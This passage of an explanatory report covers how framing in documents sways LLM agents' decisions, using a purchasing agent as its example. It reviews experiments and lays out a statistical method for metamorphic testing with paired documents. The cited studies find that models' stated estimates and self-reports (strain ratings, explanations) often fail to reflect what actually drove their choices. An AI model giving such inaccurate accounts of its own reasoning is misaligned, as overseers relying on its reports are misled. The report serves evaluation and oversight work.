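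Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that the stock is good after each result. The model starts at 50%. If the stock gains $10 in the first round, the calculation is:

P(good | gain) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

After a second gain, the same calculation starts from 0.75 and gives 0.90. A loss in the third round would bring the probability back to 0.75. In general, after n rounds with k gains, the probability is 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k)).

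The better choice depends on the probability p that the stock is good. The stock earns 10p − 5 dollars on average, which is more than the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. To maximize its average payoff, a model should therefore choose the bond after one gain, when the stock earns $2.50 on average, and the stock after two, when it earns $4.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and asked what past events or memories it brought to mind. The 691 pictures ranged from happy scenes, such as a successful marriage proposal, to upsetting ones, such as a murder. Ten volunteers rated how positive each picture was. Zheng told the model the pictures had no connection to the investment. After choosing and seeing the stock's result, the model stated the probability that the stock was good. Eight OpenAI models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families, made 4,800 choices in all.

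### The choice moved and the estimate didn't

Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from the most negative to the most positive. Each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Going from the lowest group to the highest takes nine steps, which gives an effect of about 15 points. Zheng multiplies by ten instead and gets 16.8. The stated probabilities rose by 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also stayed close to the Bayesian answers, averaging 49% when the correct average was 50%.

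A deployer who checks an agent by asking for its estimates could therefore miss the bias. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a cheerful and a gloomy version of the same report, and both times estimates a 96% chance that Birch will deliver on time. It might still order from Birch more often after reading the cheerful one. To catch this, the deployer would have to compare the agent's choices with those its estimates imply.

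In that comparison, the models bought the stock more often than their estimates justified, and earned less than if they had followed those estimates. The gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures, renamed the options "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", or told the models to base their choice only on the probability they had stated. A taste for risk could explain a constant gap, but not why happier pictures led to more stock purchases.

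The models' written memories may explain how the pictures had this effect. One model, shown a joyful man in front of a pile of money, recalled that Apple's shares had performed strongly and bought the stock. Even with the same picture, models were more likely to buy after writing a more positive description. Once Zheng accounted for the tone of these descriptions, the picture's rating no longer had a clear effect. An agent's working notes might carry a document's slant into its decisions in the same way. But Zheng didn't assign the descriptions at random, so something else could have made both the description and the choice more optimistic. The pattern was also clear only for positive pictures.

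Newer models were much less affected. Each step up in the pictures added about 2.4 points to stock choices in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, but only about 0.3 in the GPT-5.4 family. The effect was about 3 points per step when a model reported low confidence in its estimate, and 1.1 otherwise.

Text can work as well as pictures, at least on an older model. Zheng gave four copies of GPT-4o-mini extra training on either positive or negative text, then had them read a news item or a restaurant review before each choice. A positive text raised stock choices by about 20 points in the copies trained on negative text and by about 41 in those trained on positive text. These effects are far clearer than the effect of the angry scene before the gambling game, perhaps because Zheng's models had to respond to a new cue before every choice.

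### Asking for the estimate first

The order of the questions complicates the finding. In the main experiment, the model gave its estimate at the end of each round, when the picture was further back in the context and a new result had just arrived. When Zheng instead had the model give its estimate straight after describing the picture, positive pictures also raised the stated probabilities, by a small but statistically significant amount.

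The pictures therefore did affect the models' estimates. Zheng's explanation is that a cue has the most influence on the answer that comes soon after it. But the pictures still affected the choices much more than the estimates in this version, so question order doesn't explain the whole gap.

A model can also calculate the probability in this game, which it can't do when judging whether a supplier is reliable enough. Its estimate of a supplier's reliability might therefore shift along with its choice. If so, the two would agree, and the deployer would learn nothing by comparing them. The deployer would instead have to compare the model's estimates from the two versions of the report.

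### Value-laden, temporal and vivid wording

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of framing inside the model. They first built FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-option decisions. The decisions cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's duties to work, family and friends.

Language models rewrote these decisions in three ways. *Value-laden* framing stresses a value such as security or freedom without naming it. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". *Temporal* framing describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. *Vivid* framing describes one option as an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

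The researchers ran each version ten times and took the majority answer. They counted a flip when that answer differed from the majority answer to the original. They also measured flips after a plain paraphrase, which changed the words without adding a frame. The table shows both flip rates for the three main models.

| Model | Value-laden | Its paraphrase | Temporal | Its paraphrase | Vivid | Its paraphrase |
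|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 18.0% | 30.2% | 23.3% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 15.9% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 21.5% | 37.9% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, but many of those flips would have happened with any rewording. Across six models, the flip rate was 21.3 percentage points higher with value-laden framing than with a paraphrase, and 8.6 points higher with temporal framing. Vivid framing caused no more flips than a paraphrase did.

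Even these differences probably overstate the effect of an ordinary document. The rewritten documents always favoured the option the model had not chosen at first. A real report is just as likely to favour the option an agent already prefers, in which case its slant would not change the agent's choice.

Some of the rewriting also seems to have changed the facts. In the original version of one moral dilemma, a future disaster "might extinguish human civilization". In the value-laden version, it is "a certain and absolute future disaster", and sacrificing a child is the only action that will prevent it. The researchers present this rewrite as an example that earned top marks for quality, including for preserving the facts. A model that changed its answer may have been responding to the more certain threat.

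Temporal framing raises a similar problem in medical triage, where it produced flip rates of 55% to 79%. Imminent harm is a good reason to treat a patient first, so if the new wording says that the consequences of one option will come "right now", a model could reasonably take that as information about urgency.

### Reading the hidden layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers called *hidden states*, and the model converts the final ones into a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

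Hwang and colleagues measured how far each frame had moved the scores away from the model's original choice at each layer, then compared the decisions that flipped with those that didn't. The two groups looked much the same in the early layers and separated sharply in the last few. With value-laden framing, small differences appeared from the middle layers onwards. When converted into words, Mistral's hidden states produced terms such as "immediate" and "instantly" under temporal framing, but mostly unreadable fragments under value-laden framing.

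The logit lens can't establish the researchers' conclusion that framing takes effect late in the process and directly governs the decision. It shows where a difference becomes readable, which may not be where it began. A flip is a change in the final scores, so the two groups have to separate by the last layer whatever caused the change. Earlier layers may also hold relevant information in a form that the final conversion can't read. The word "immediate" might appear simply because the rewritten option contained it.

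To test for a cause, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the decision changes with it. The remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose, VALIGN, does this. It involves no retraining and works while the model is running, in three parts:

- A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and let its core values guide its judgment.
- An edit about two-thirds of the way through the layers pushes the hidden state in a direction that the researchers extracted when they asked the model about its values.
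- A second edit removes the four directions in which hidden states varied most when the temporal or vivid wording changed.

VALIGN cut the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. Without the second edit, Llama's flip rate under temporal framing rose from 13.3% to 45.6%, while its rate under value-laden framing barely changed. This is causal evidence that the removed directions affect how Llama responds to temporal wording.

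However, 45.6% is well above the 30.2% that Llama scored with no remedy. The other two parts of VALIGN evidently made temporal framing worse, and the second edit may partly have reversed that effect. The experiment doesn't show what the second edit would do on its own.

A deployer who uses a model over the internet usually can't edit its hidden states, but can write a system prompt. A general system prompt about relying on values lowered Qwen's flip rate to 22.0%, almost as far as the full method did. It helped Llama less (a flip rate of 20.8%) and Mistral hardly at all (21.0%).

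All three models had flip rates above 50% when told to evaluate the options objectively. Choosing at random between two options would give a flip rate of 50%, so this instruction may have made the answers more erratic without making the frames more persuasive.

### What a model reports about itself

The simplest check would be to ask the agent what influenced it, but that works only if its answer reflects what happened and not just what sounds right in context. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about their own state meet this standard.

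GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With every tool call, they also had to describe their current state in a few words and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs they had a second tool, described as resetting their processing to a neutral baseline, with a suggestion to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

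After the models used the second tool, their strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to finishing the task. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. In other runs, the second tool had a neutral description and only checked the system's status. All four models' ratings fell less in those runs, and Claude's didn't fall at all.

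The models chose when to use the tools, and the reset tool was described as an option for when strain was high. Some of the fall in strain could therefore be an ordinary return from a peak. But strain also rose less over the whole session in the runs with the reset tool, and that comparison doesn't depend on when the models used it.

Szeider then varied the tool's description and its message separately. The soothing description with a plainer message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the original tool did. The soothing message with a plainer description lowered Gemini's ratings as much as the soothing description did, lowered Claude's and Grok's less, and had no effect on GPT-5.1's. Szeider also told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions succeeded and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used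 the tool. Claude stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

The models may have written what fitted the description without any relevant internal change. Or the description may have changed their internal processing, which they then reported accurately, as a patient can truthfully report less pain after taking a placebo. The experiment can't show which happened. Either way, the rating was a poor guide to how the task was going.

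Szeider warns that a tool described as a confidence boost might raise an agent's reported confidence even if the tool does nothing. A tool described as a "quality check" on a supplier's site might have the same effect, though nobody has tested this. Inflated confidence could matter to a deployer whose harness refers a purchase to the manager only when the agent reports low confidence.

A rating of strain doesn't explain a choice, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the reasons an agent gives for picking Birch. Szeider cites earlier work that examines models' explanations more directly. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that features planted in a prompt could bias a model's written reasoning, and in 2024 Madsen and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were often unfaithful. Wan and colleagues' models were also poor at judging which passages would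 convince them. Models do have some useful self-knowledge, though. Szeider also cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could judge fairly well which questions they were able to answer.

Szeider suggests that training on human ratings may be one cause, because it could reward plausible-sounding reports over accurate ones. The experiment did not test this conjecture, since all four models probably had such training and there was no model without it for comparison.

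Zheng gave GPT-4o-mini extra training to test directly how training text affects its choices, rather than its self-reports. The copy trained on good financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the copy trained on bad news chose it 34% of the time. For copies trained on positive and negative restaurant reviews, the figures were 51% and 42%. The tone of training text can change how much risk a model takes, even when the text has nothing to do with investing.

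## How a deployer can test an agent

Framing effects vary so much between models, and between decisions by the same model, that a deployer can't use published experiments to predict how its own agent will behave. The deployer has to run its own test, often without knowing the right answer.

### Testing without an answer key

The purchasing manager asked for "the better supplier", so a tester can't mark the choice between Alder and Birch as right or wrong. But the choice shouldn't depend on whether the report opens with a tribute to a colleague, and the tester can check that. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship to each other, rather than comparing each output with a correct answer.

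A *metamorphic relation* states how two inputs differ and what should then be true of the outputs. The outputs should often be the same, but not always. For example, if Birch raises its price and nothing else changes, the agent should not become more likely to choose Birch. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) adds that the prompt has to stay constant while the input text changes. In the pump purchase, the tester therefore edits only the documents and keeps the manager's request and the standing instructions fixed.

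*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested seven open models on 19 problems from science, mathematics and economics. Each problem appeared in its original form and in seven variants, which paraphrased it, reordered its facts, added clarifying detail, cut it to the essentials, presented it as an academic exercise, presented it as a business task, or added a contrast with another scenario or a common mistake. The researchers scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and counted an answer as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

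The share of stable answers ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B. Academic and business settings made little difference to most models. Adding a contrast lowered every model's average score, by 0.09 to 0.45, but the researchers acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. They also conclude that larger models are less stable than smaller ones from the same family. That holds for Qwen3, but the larger gpt-oss model gave stable answers 64.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the smaller one.

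A deployer should copy the design but measure the results differently. Each model answered each version only once, with random sampling on, so some of the instability is ordinary variation between runs. Text similarity is also a poor measure of whether a decision changed, since "Order from Alder" and "Order from Birch" are nearly the same sentence. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead compares the state of the world after the agent has finished. Two wordings of a request to book a meeting pass if both result in the same meeting in the calendar, whatever the agent wrote along the way.

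### Deciding what should change the choice

The best decision to test first is one where a bad choice would have serious consequences, the agent acts without approval, and outsiders write the documents. The tester then lists changes to those documents and writes down what effect, if any, each should have on the decision, using the earlier rule for when a shift is an error. The tester needs to do this before running anything, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

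| Change to the documents | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A tribute to a colleague opens the reliability report | Same supplier |
| The report gives late deliveries instead of on-time deliveries, for both suppliers | Same supplier |
| Birch's page gains "a superb pump from a wonderful team" | Same supplier |
| Birch's price rises by €20 | Birch no more likely than before |
| Birch's on-time rate falls from 96% to 88% | Alder, which is now both cheaper and more punctual |

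The last row matters because an agent that always picked the first supplier on the form would pass the first three tests, and only a pair with different facts would expose it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds of check in its design, with cases where a real effect is known to exist and a comparison of a model with itself, where there should be none.

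The tester needs many purchasing scenarios, ideally taken from the company's past orders. Choices between nearly equal options are the most sensitive test, but a test made up only of these exaggerates the effect on ordinary business. If only one order in five is that close, and the frame never affects the rest, a shift of 9 percentage points in the test means a shift of about 2 points across all orders.

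A language model can draft the paired versions, but people should check that the facts match. Two checkers who don't know which version is meant to favour which supplier could each list every factual claim in both documents and compare the lists. They should look for small changes in certainty, such as "might" becoming "will". Some of the rewritten dilemmas in the FRAGILE benchmark contained unintended changes of this kind.

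Each pair also needs a third version as a control. This can be a plain paraphrase, like those in FRAGILE. If the framing is an added passage, such as the tribute, the control can instead add a dull passage of the same length.

### Running the whole agent

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as is practical. Here that means using the same harness, tools, instructions and summarising steps as in normal work. The tester puts each version of the report where the real one would be and lets the agent find it, because pasting both versions into a chat window would test the model but not the agent. The order form has to be a copy that sends nothing, since 400 test runs of the original request would otherwise buy 80,000 pumps.

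If the test uses real retrieval, the agent might not see a reworded report, because its embedding is slightly different and it could drop out of the search results. This is also an effect of wording, but rewriting the agent's instructions wouldn't fix it. The deployer should therefore log whether the agent retrieved and opened the document. Repeating some of the pairs with the document already in the context would separate the effect on the search from the effect on the agent's choice.

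Besides the final answer, the log should record what the agent did. The most important entry is its action, which might be an order to either supplier, no order, or a referral to the manager. The pages it opened and the number of searches it ran are also useful, because a frame can shorten the search without changing this particular order. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly separates consistency into whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take the same steps and use similar resources.

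The tester needs to run each version at least twice, with identical input and a fresh context each time. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, because the same agent frequently reached different outcomes under identical conditions. The tester should alternate between versions rather than finish one before starting the other. Otherwise, if the supplier updates the model halfway through, the update could create a difference that looks like an effect of framing.

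### Counting the flips

Suppose the manufacturer tests 200 past purchases, each a choice between two suppliers. In the framed version, one supplier's page contains praise, and in the neutral version it contains filler. These are invented results from one run of each version:

| | Framed version: praised supplier | Framed version: other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version: praised supplier | 80 | 12 |
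| Neutral version: other supplier | 30 | 78 |

The decision changed in 42 of the 200 pairs, so the *flip rate* is 21%. In 30 of those pairs the decision moved towards the praised supplier, and in 12 it moved away. The *directional shift* is the difference, 18 of 200, or 9 percentage points. This equals the rise in the praised supplier's share of orders from 46% (92 of 200) to 55% (110 of 200).

Some of those flips would have happened even if the framing had stayed the same. Suppose two runs of the same version disagree in 8% of purchases, averaged over the neutral and framed versions. This is the *same-input variation*, and subtracting it from the flip rate leaves an excess of 13 percentage points.

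The excess has a precise meaning. For one purchase, let p be the chance that the agent picks the praised supplier in the neutral version, and q the chance in the framed version. If the runs are independent:

- A neutral run and a framed run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- Two runs of the same version disagree, on average, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).
- The first minus the second is (q − p)².

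So the excess is the average squared change in the agent's chance of picking the praised supplier. It is large when the frame reverses some decisions, and tiny when it changes all of them slightly. If praise had raised that chance by 9 points for every purchase, the excess would have been only 0.09², or 0.8 points. A deployer who looked only at the excess could miss that uniform change, while one who looked only at the directional shift would miss reversals that cancel out.

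Judging from the two numbers together, the effect in this example seems to be concentrated in certain purchases. The same numbers would result if, for example, 22 purchases reliably switched to the praised supplier, four reliably switched away, and 16 flipped at random, eight in each direction. The next step is to read the logs of the purchases that switch on every repeat and see what they have in common.

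The paraphrase control works the same way. If the plain paraphrase had a flip rate of 11%, 3 of the 13 excess points would come from rewording in general and 10 from the praise.

### Testing the shift against a tolerance

If praise made no difference, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, and 42 flips would split roughly 21 to 21. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, measures how far the actual split is from even:

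(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the praise had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.6% of the time. The praise therefore probably had an effect. The calculation leaves out the 158 pairs that didn't flip, because they contain no information about the direction of the change.

The tester also needs a confidence interval, because McNemar's test doesn't give the size of the effect. The standard error of the shift is √(42 − 18²/200) / 200, or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval is the observed 9-point shift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 to 15 points.

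Suppose the purchasing manager had decided in advance that a shift of up to 5 points in either direction was acceptable. To show that the agent meets this tolerance, the manager would need the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5. Statisticians call this *equivalence testing*, and many use a 90% interval, which here runs from about 4 to 14. The agent fails with either interval. This doesn't prove that the true shift is above 5 points, since 3 or 4 would also fit the data, but the deployer still lacks evidence that the agent is robust.

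A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the agent is robust. Suppose the manufacturer had tested only 40 purchases and found six flips towards the praised supplier and three away. McNemar's statistic would be 1.0, far from significant, and a careless tester might call the agent robust. But the estimated shift is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 22, so flattering descriptions might be moving a fifth of the agent's close orders to the praised supplier.

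The deployer also has to set the tolerance before seeing the results. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, a comparison of AI systems that grade counselling sessions, the researchers ran equivalence tests but declined to claim equivalence, because they hadn't justified their limits in advance.

### How many pairs to run

The number of pairs depends on the flip rate and on the size of shift that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift with McNemar's test, a good approximation is:

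pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / shift²

At a flip rate of 21%, detecting a shift of 9 points takes about 200 pairs, and detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 660. Showing that the agent is robust takes more. Even if the true shift were zero, the tester would need about 880 pairs for an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that fits inside ±5 points. At a flip rate of 8%, the same test would take about 340 pairs.

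Repeating runs can reduce the number of purchases needed, because averaging removes some of the random variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on typical benchmarks, variation between runs is larger than variation between questions, so averaging helps a lot. In the pump example it helps less, because most of the flips are excess. Running each version five times would cut the number of purchases needed from 880 to about 610 but raise the number of runs from about 1,800 to 6,100. Adding purchases is the better use of the money unless the company has run out of suitable ones.

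These figures all assume that the pairs are independent. They aren't if the tester writes 20 purchase scenarios and produces ten variants of each, since an agent swayed by praise for one pump will often be swayed by praise for a nearly identical one. The usual correction is the *design effect*, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives for paired tests as 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of pairs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the differences within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten variants and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 200 pairs then give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval around the 9-point shift widens to between −1 and 19 points. Because that interval includes zero, the shift is no longer significant.

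Real design effects can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a study of coding models with 36 tasks, each run 13 times, for 468 pairs per model. The sample size was planned as if all pairs were independent, but the design effects were 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, 468 pairs give about as much information as 38 independent pairs.

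The simplest way to handle this is to resample whole scenarios when calculating the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with paraphrases of the same question, and *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, has a function for it. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between scenarios and between runs together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes that approach in AI 800-3. With either method, adding variants of the same 20 scenarios does not increase the number of independent scenarios.

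Testing many frames also makes false alarms more likely. If a deployer tries six frames on four decisions and none has any effect, the chance that at least one of 24 independent tests is significant at the 0.05 level is about 71%. *evalci* offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm and compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The praise result, with a p-value of about 0.006, would pass as the strongest of five tests (a threshold of 0.01) but not of 24 (0.002). The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, which suits an early screen where a few wasted investigations don't matter.

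These corrections make effects harder to find, so a deployer shouldn't use them to explain away a worrying result. They also aren't needed to claim that the agent meets its tolerance on every frame, because that claim already requires every interval to fall within the tolerance, and adding tests makes that requirement harder to meet.

### Who sets the tolerance, and when to test again

The person responsible for the purchasing budget should set the tolerance, with advice from someone who understands the statistics. The team that built the agent has an interest in making it generous. The tolerance is easier to judge as a number of orders than as a percentage. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow a shift as large as the 50 orders a year in the earlier example. If the suppliers are nearly equal, that shift may cost almost nothing. If the orders all go to one supplier that has learned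 to write for agents, the manager may object to it. The tolerance can't be zero, because no finite number of pairs could show that an agent met it.

Decisions with worse consequences need tighter tolerances. A framework for US bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) suggests classifying an agent by its potential consequences, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the framework's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that recommends a supplier could have a looser tolerance than one that places the order.

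A passing result applies to the agent as it was when tested. The clearest reason to repeat the test is a new model version, even a more capable one. The Princeton University researchers compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Small updates can matter too. The preview and official versions of one Gemini model favoured opposite rows of the same shop page. The test should also be repeated after changes to the standing instructions, the search system, the order form or the way the harness summarises long documents, and when the documents themselves change, for example because the company starts buying from a marketplace whose sellers write more promotional pages.

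A deployer doesn't have to run the full test every time. It could run a fixed set of perhaps 50 pairs, then run the larger set if the results look odd. Fifty pairs can reveal a large change, but they are too few to show that framing doesn't affect the agent. Some scenarios should be new each time, because a team that keeps adjusting the agent to pass the same pairs will eventually fit it to those pairs without making it less sensitive to framing in general.

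### When a fix goes too far

Suppose the manufacturer responds to its 9-point shift by telling the agent to disregard promotional language and rely only on the specification. On a new run, the shift falls to 2 points. But the agent may now also disregard a customer's report that the seals fail in cold weather, because the report appears on a page full of praise.

The pairs with different facts can detect this. Suppose the agent responded correctly to 95% of real changes in a supplier's record before the fix, but to only 70% afterwards. Out of 1,000 close orders a year, the fix stops framing from changing about 70 decisions. If 100 of the 1,000 orders involve a real problem with a supplier, the agent now misses 30 of the problems instead of five. If a decision changed by framing costs €200 on average, because the suppliers were nearly equal, and a missed problem costs €2,000, the fix saves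 €14,000 a year but adds €50,000 in losses from missed problems.

These numbers are invented, and no published experiment has measured this trade-off in a purchasing agent. The nearest evidence comes from the attempts to reduce political slant, which also made the models' answers leave out neutral facts. A deployer should therefore report both results for every fix, measured on pairs the team didn't see while developing it.

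A fix can also overcorrect, because an agent that learns to distrust praised products could start to penalise them. The shift would then be negative, so the tolerance needs a limit in both directions.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's security work is about attacks. In January 2026, it asked deployers and others for advice on securing AI agents, including ways to limit and monitor an agent's access (NIST, 2026). In November, it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them, and its intended readers include people who deploy such systems. A true report with a slanted opening does not fit naturally into the draft's classification, because it involves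 no attacker.

A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, comes closer to covering framing tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces it as a set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents, and names deployers as part of its main audience. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft covers sensitivity to the wording of prompts and the number of trials per item. It also warns that variations in prompt format or in "task environmental conditions" can produce systematic differences in results. A supplier's report is part of an agent's task environment, so a framing test would fit within these practices, but the warning is general and doesn't give a procedure for testing with paired documents.

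The International Network's guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, applies less well to framing tests of agents. Such a test is both an agentic evaluation and a "propensity" evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guidance leaves out both kinds and mainly covers tests of what models can do.

The most relevant binding duties in the European Union's AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that buys pumps would usually fall outside them. In the version published in 2024, Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That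 last duty could plausibly apply to a one-sided set of documents, but it would be harder to apply to a balanced set with loaded wording.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment. It covers attacks separately, so this requirement isn't limited to deliberate manipulation. But the duty falls mainly on the provider, and the article doesn't mention the framing of documents or require anyone to test for it.

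None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Following amendments in 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. The technical standards that should spell out the requirements are also late. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

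The OCC's framework for banks includes testing among its 16 components, and it addresses the consequences of an agent's failure whether or not anyone caused the failure deliberately. But it guides examiners and is not a rule for banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations. "Super intelligence" in the title is the US government's new name for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary agents too.
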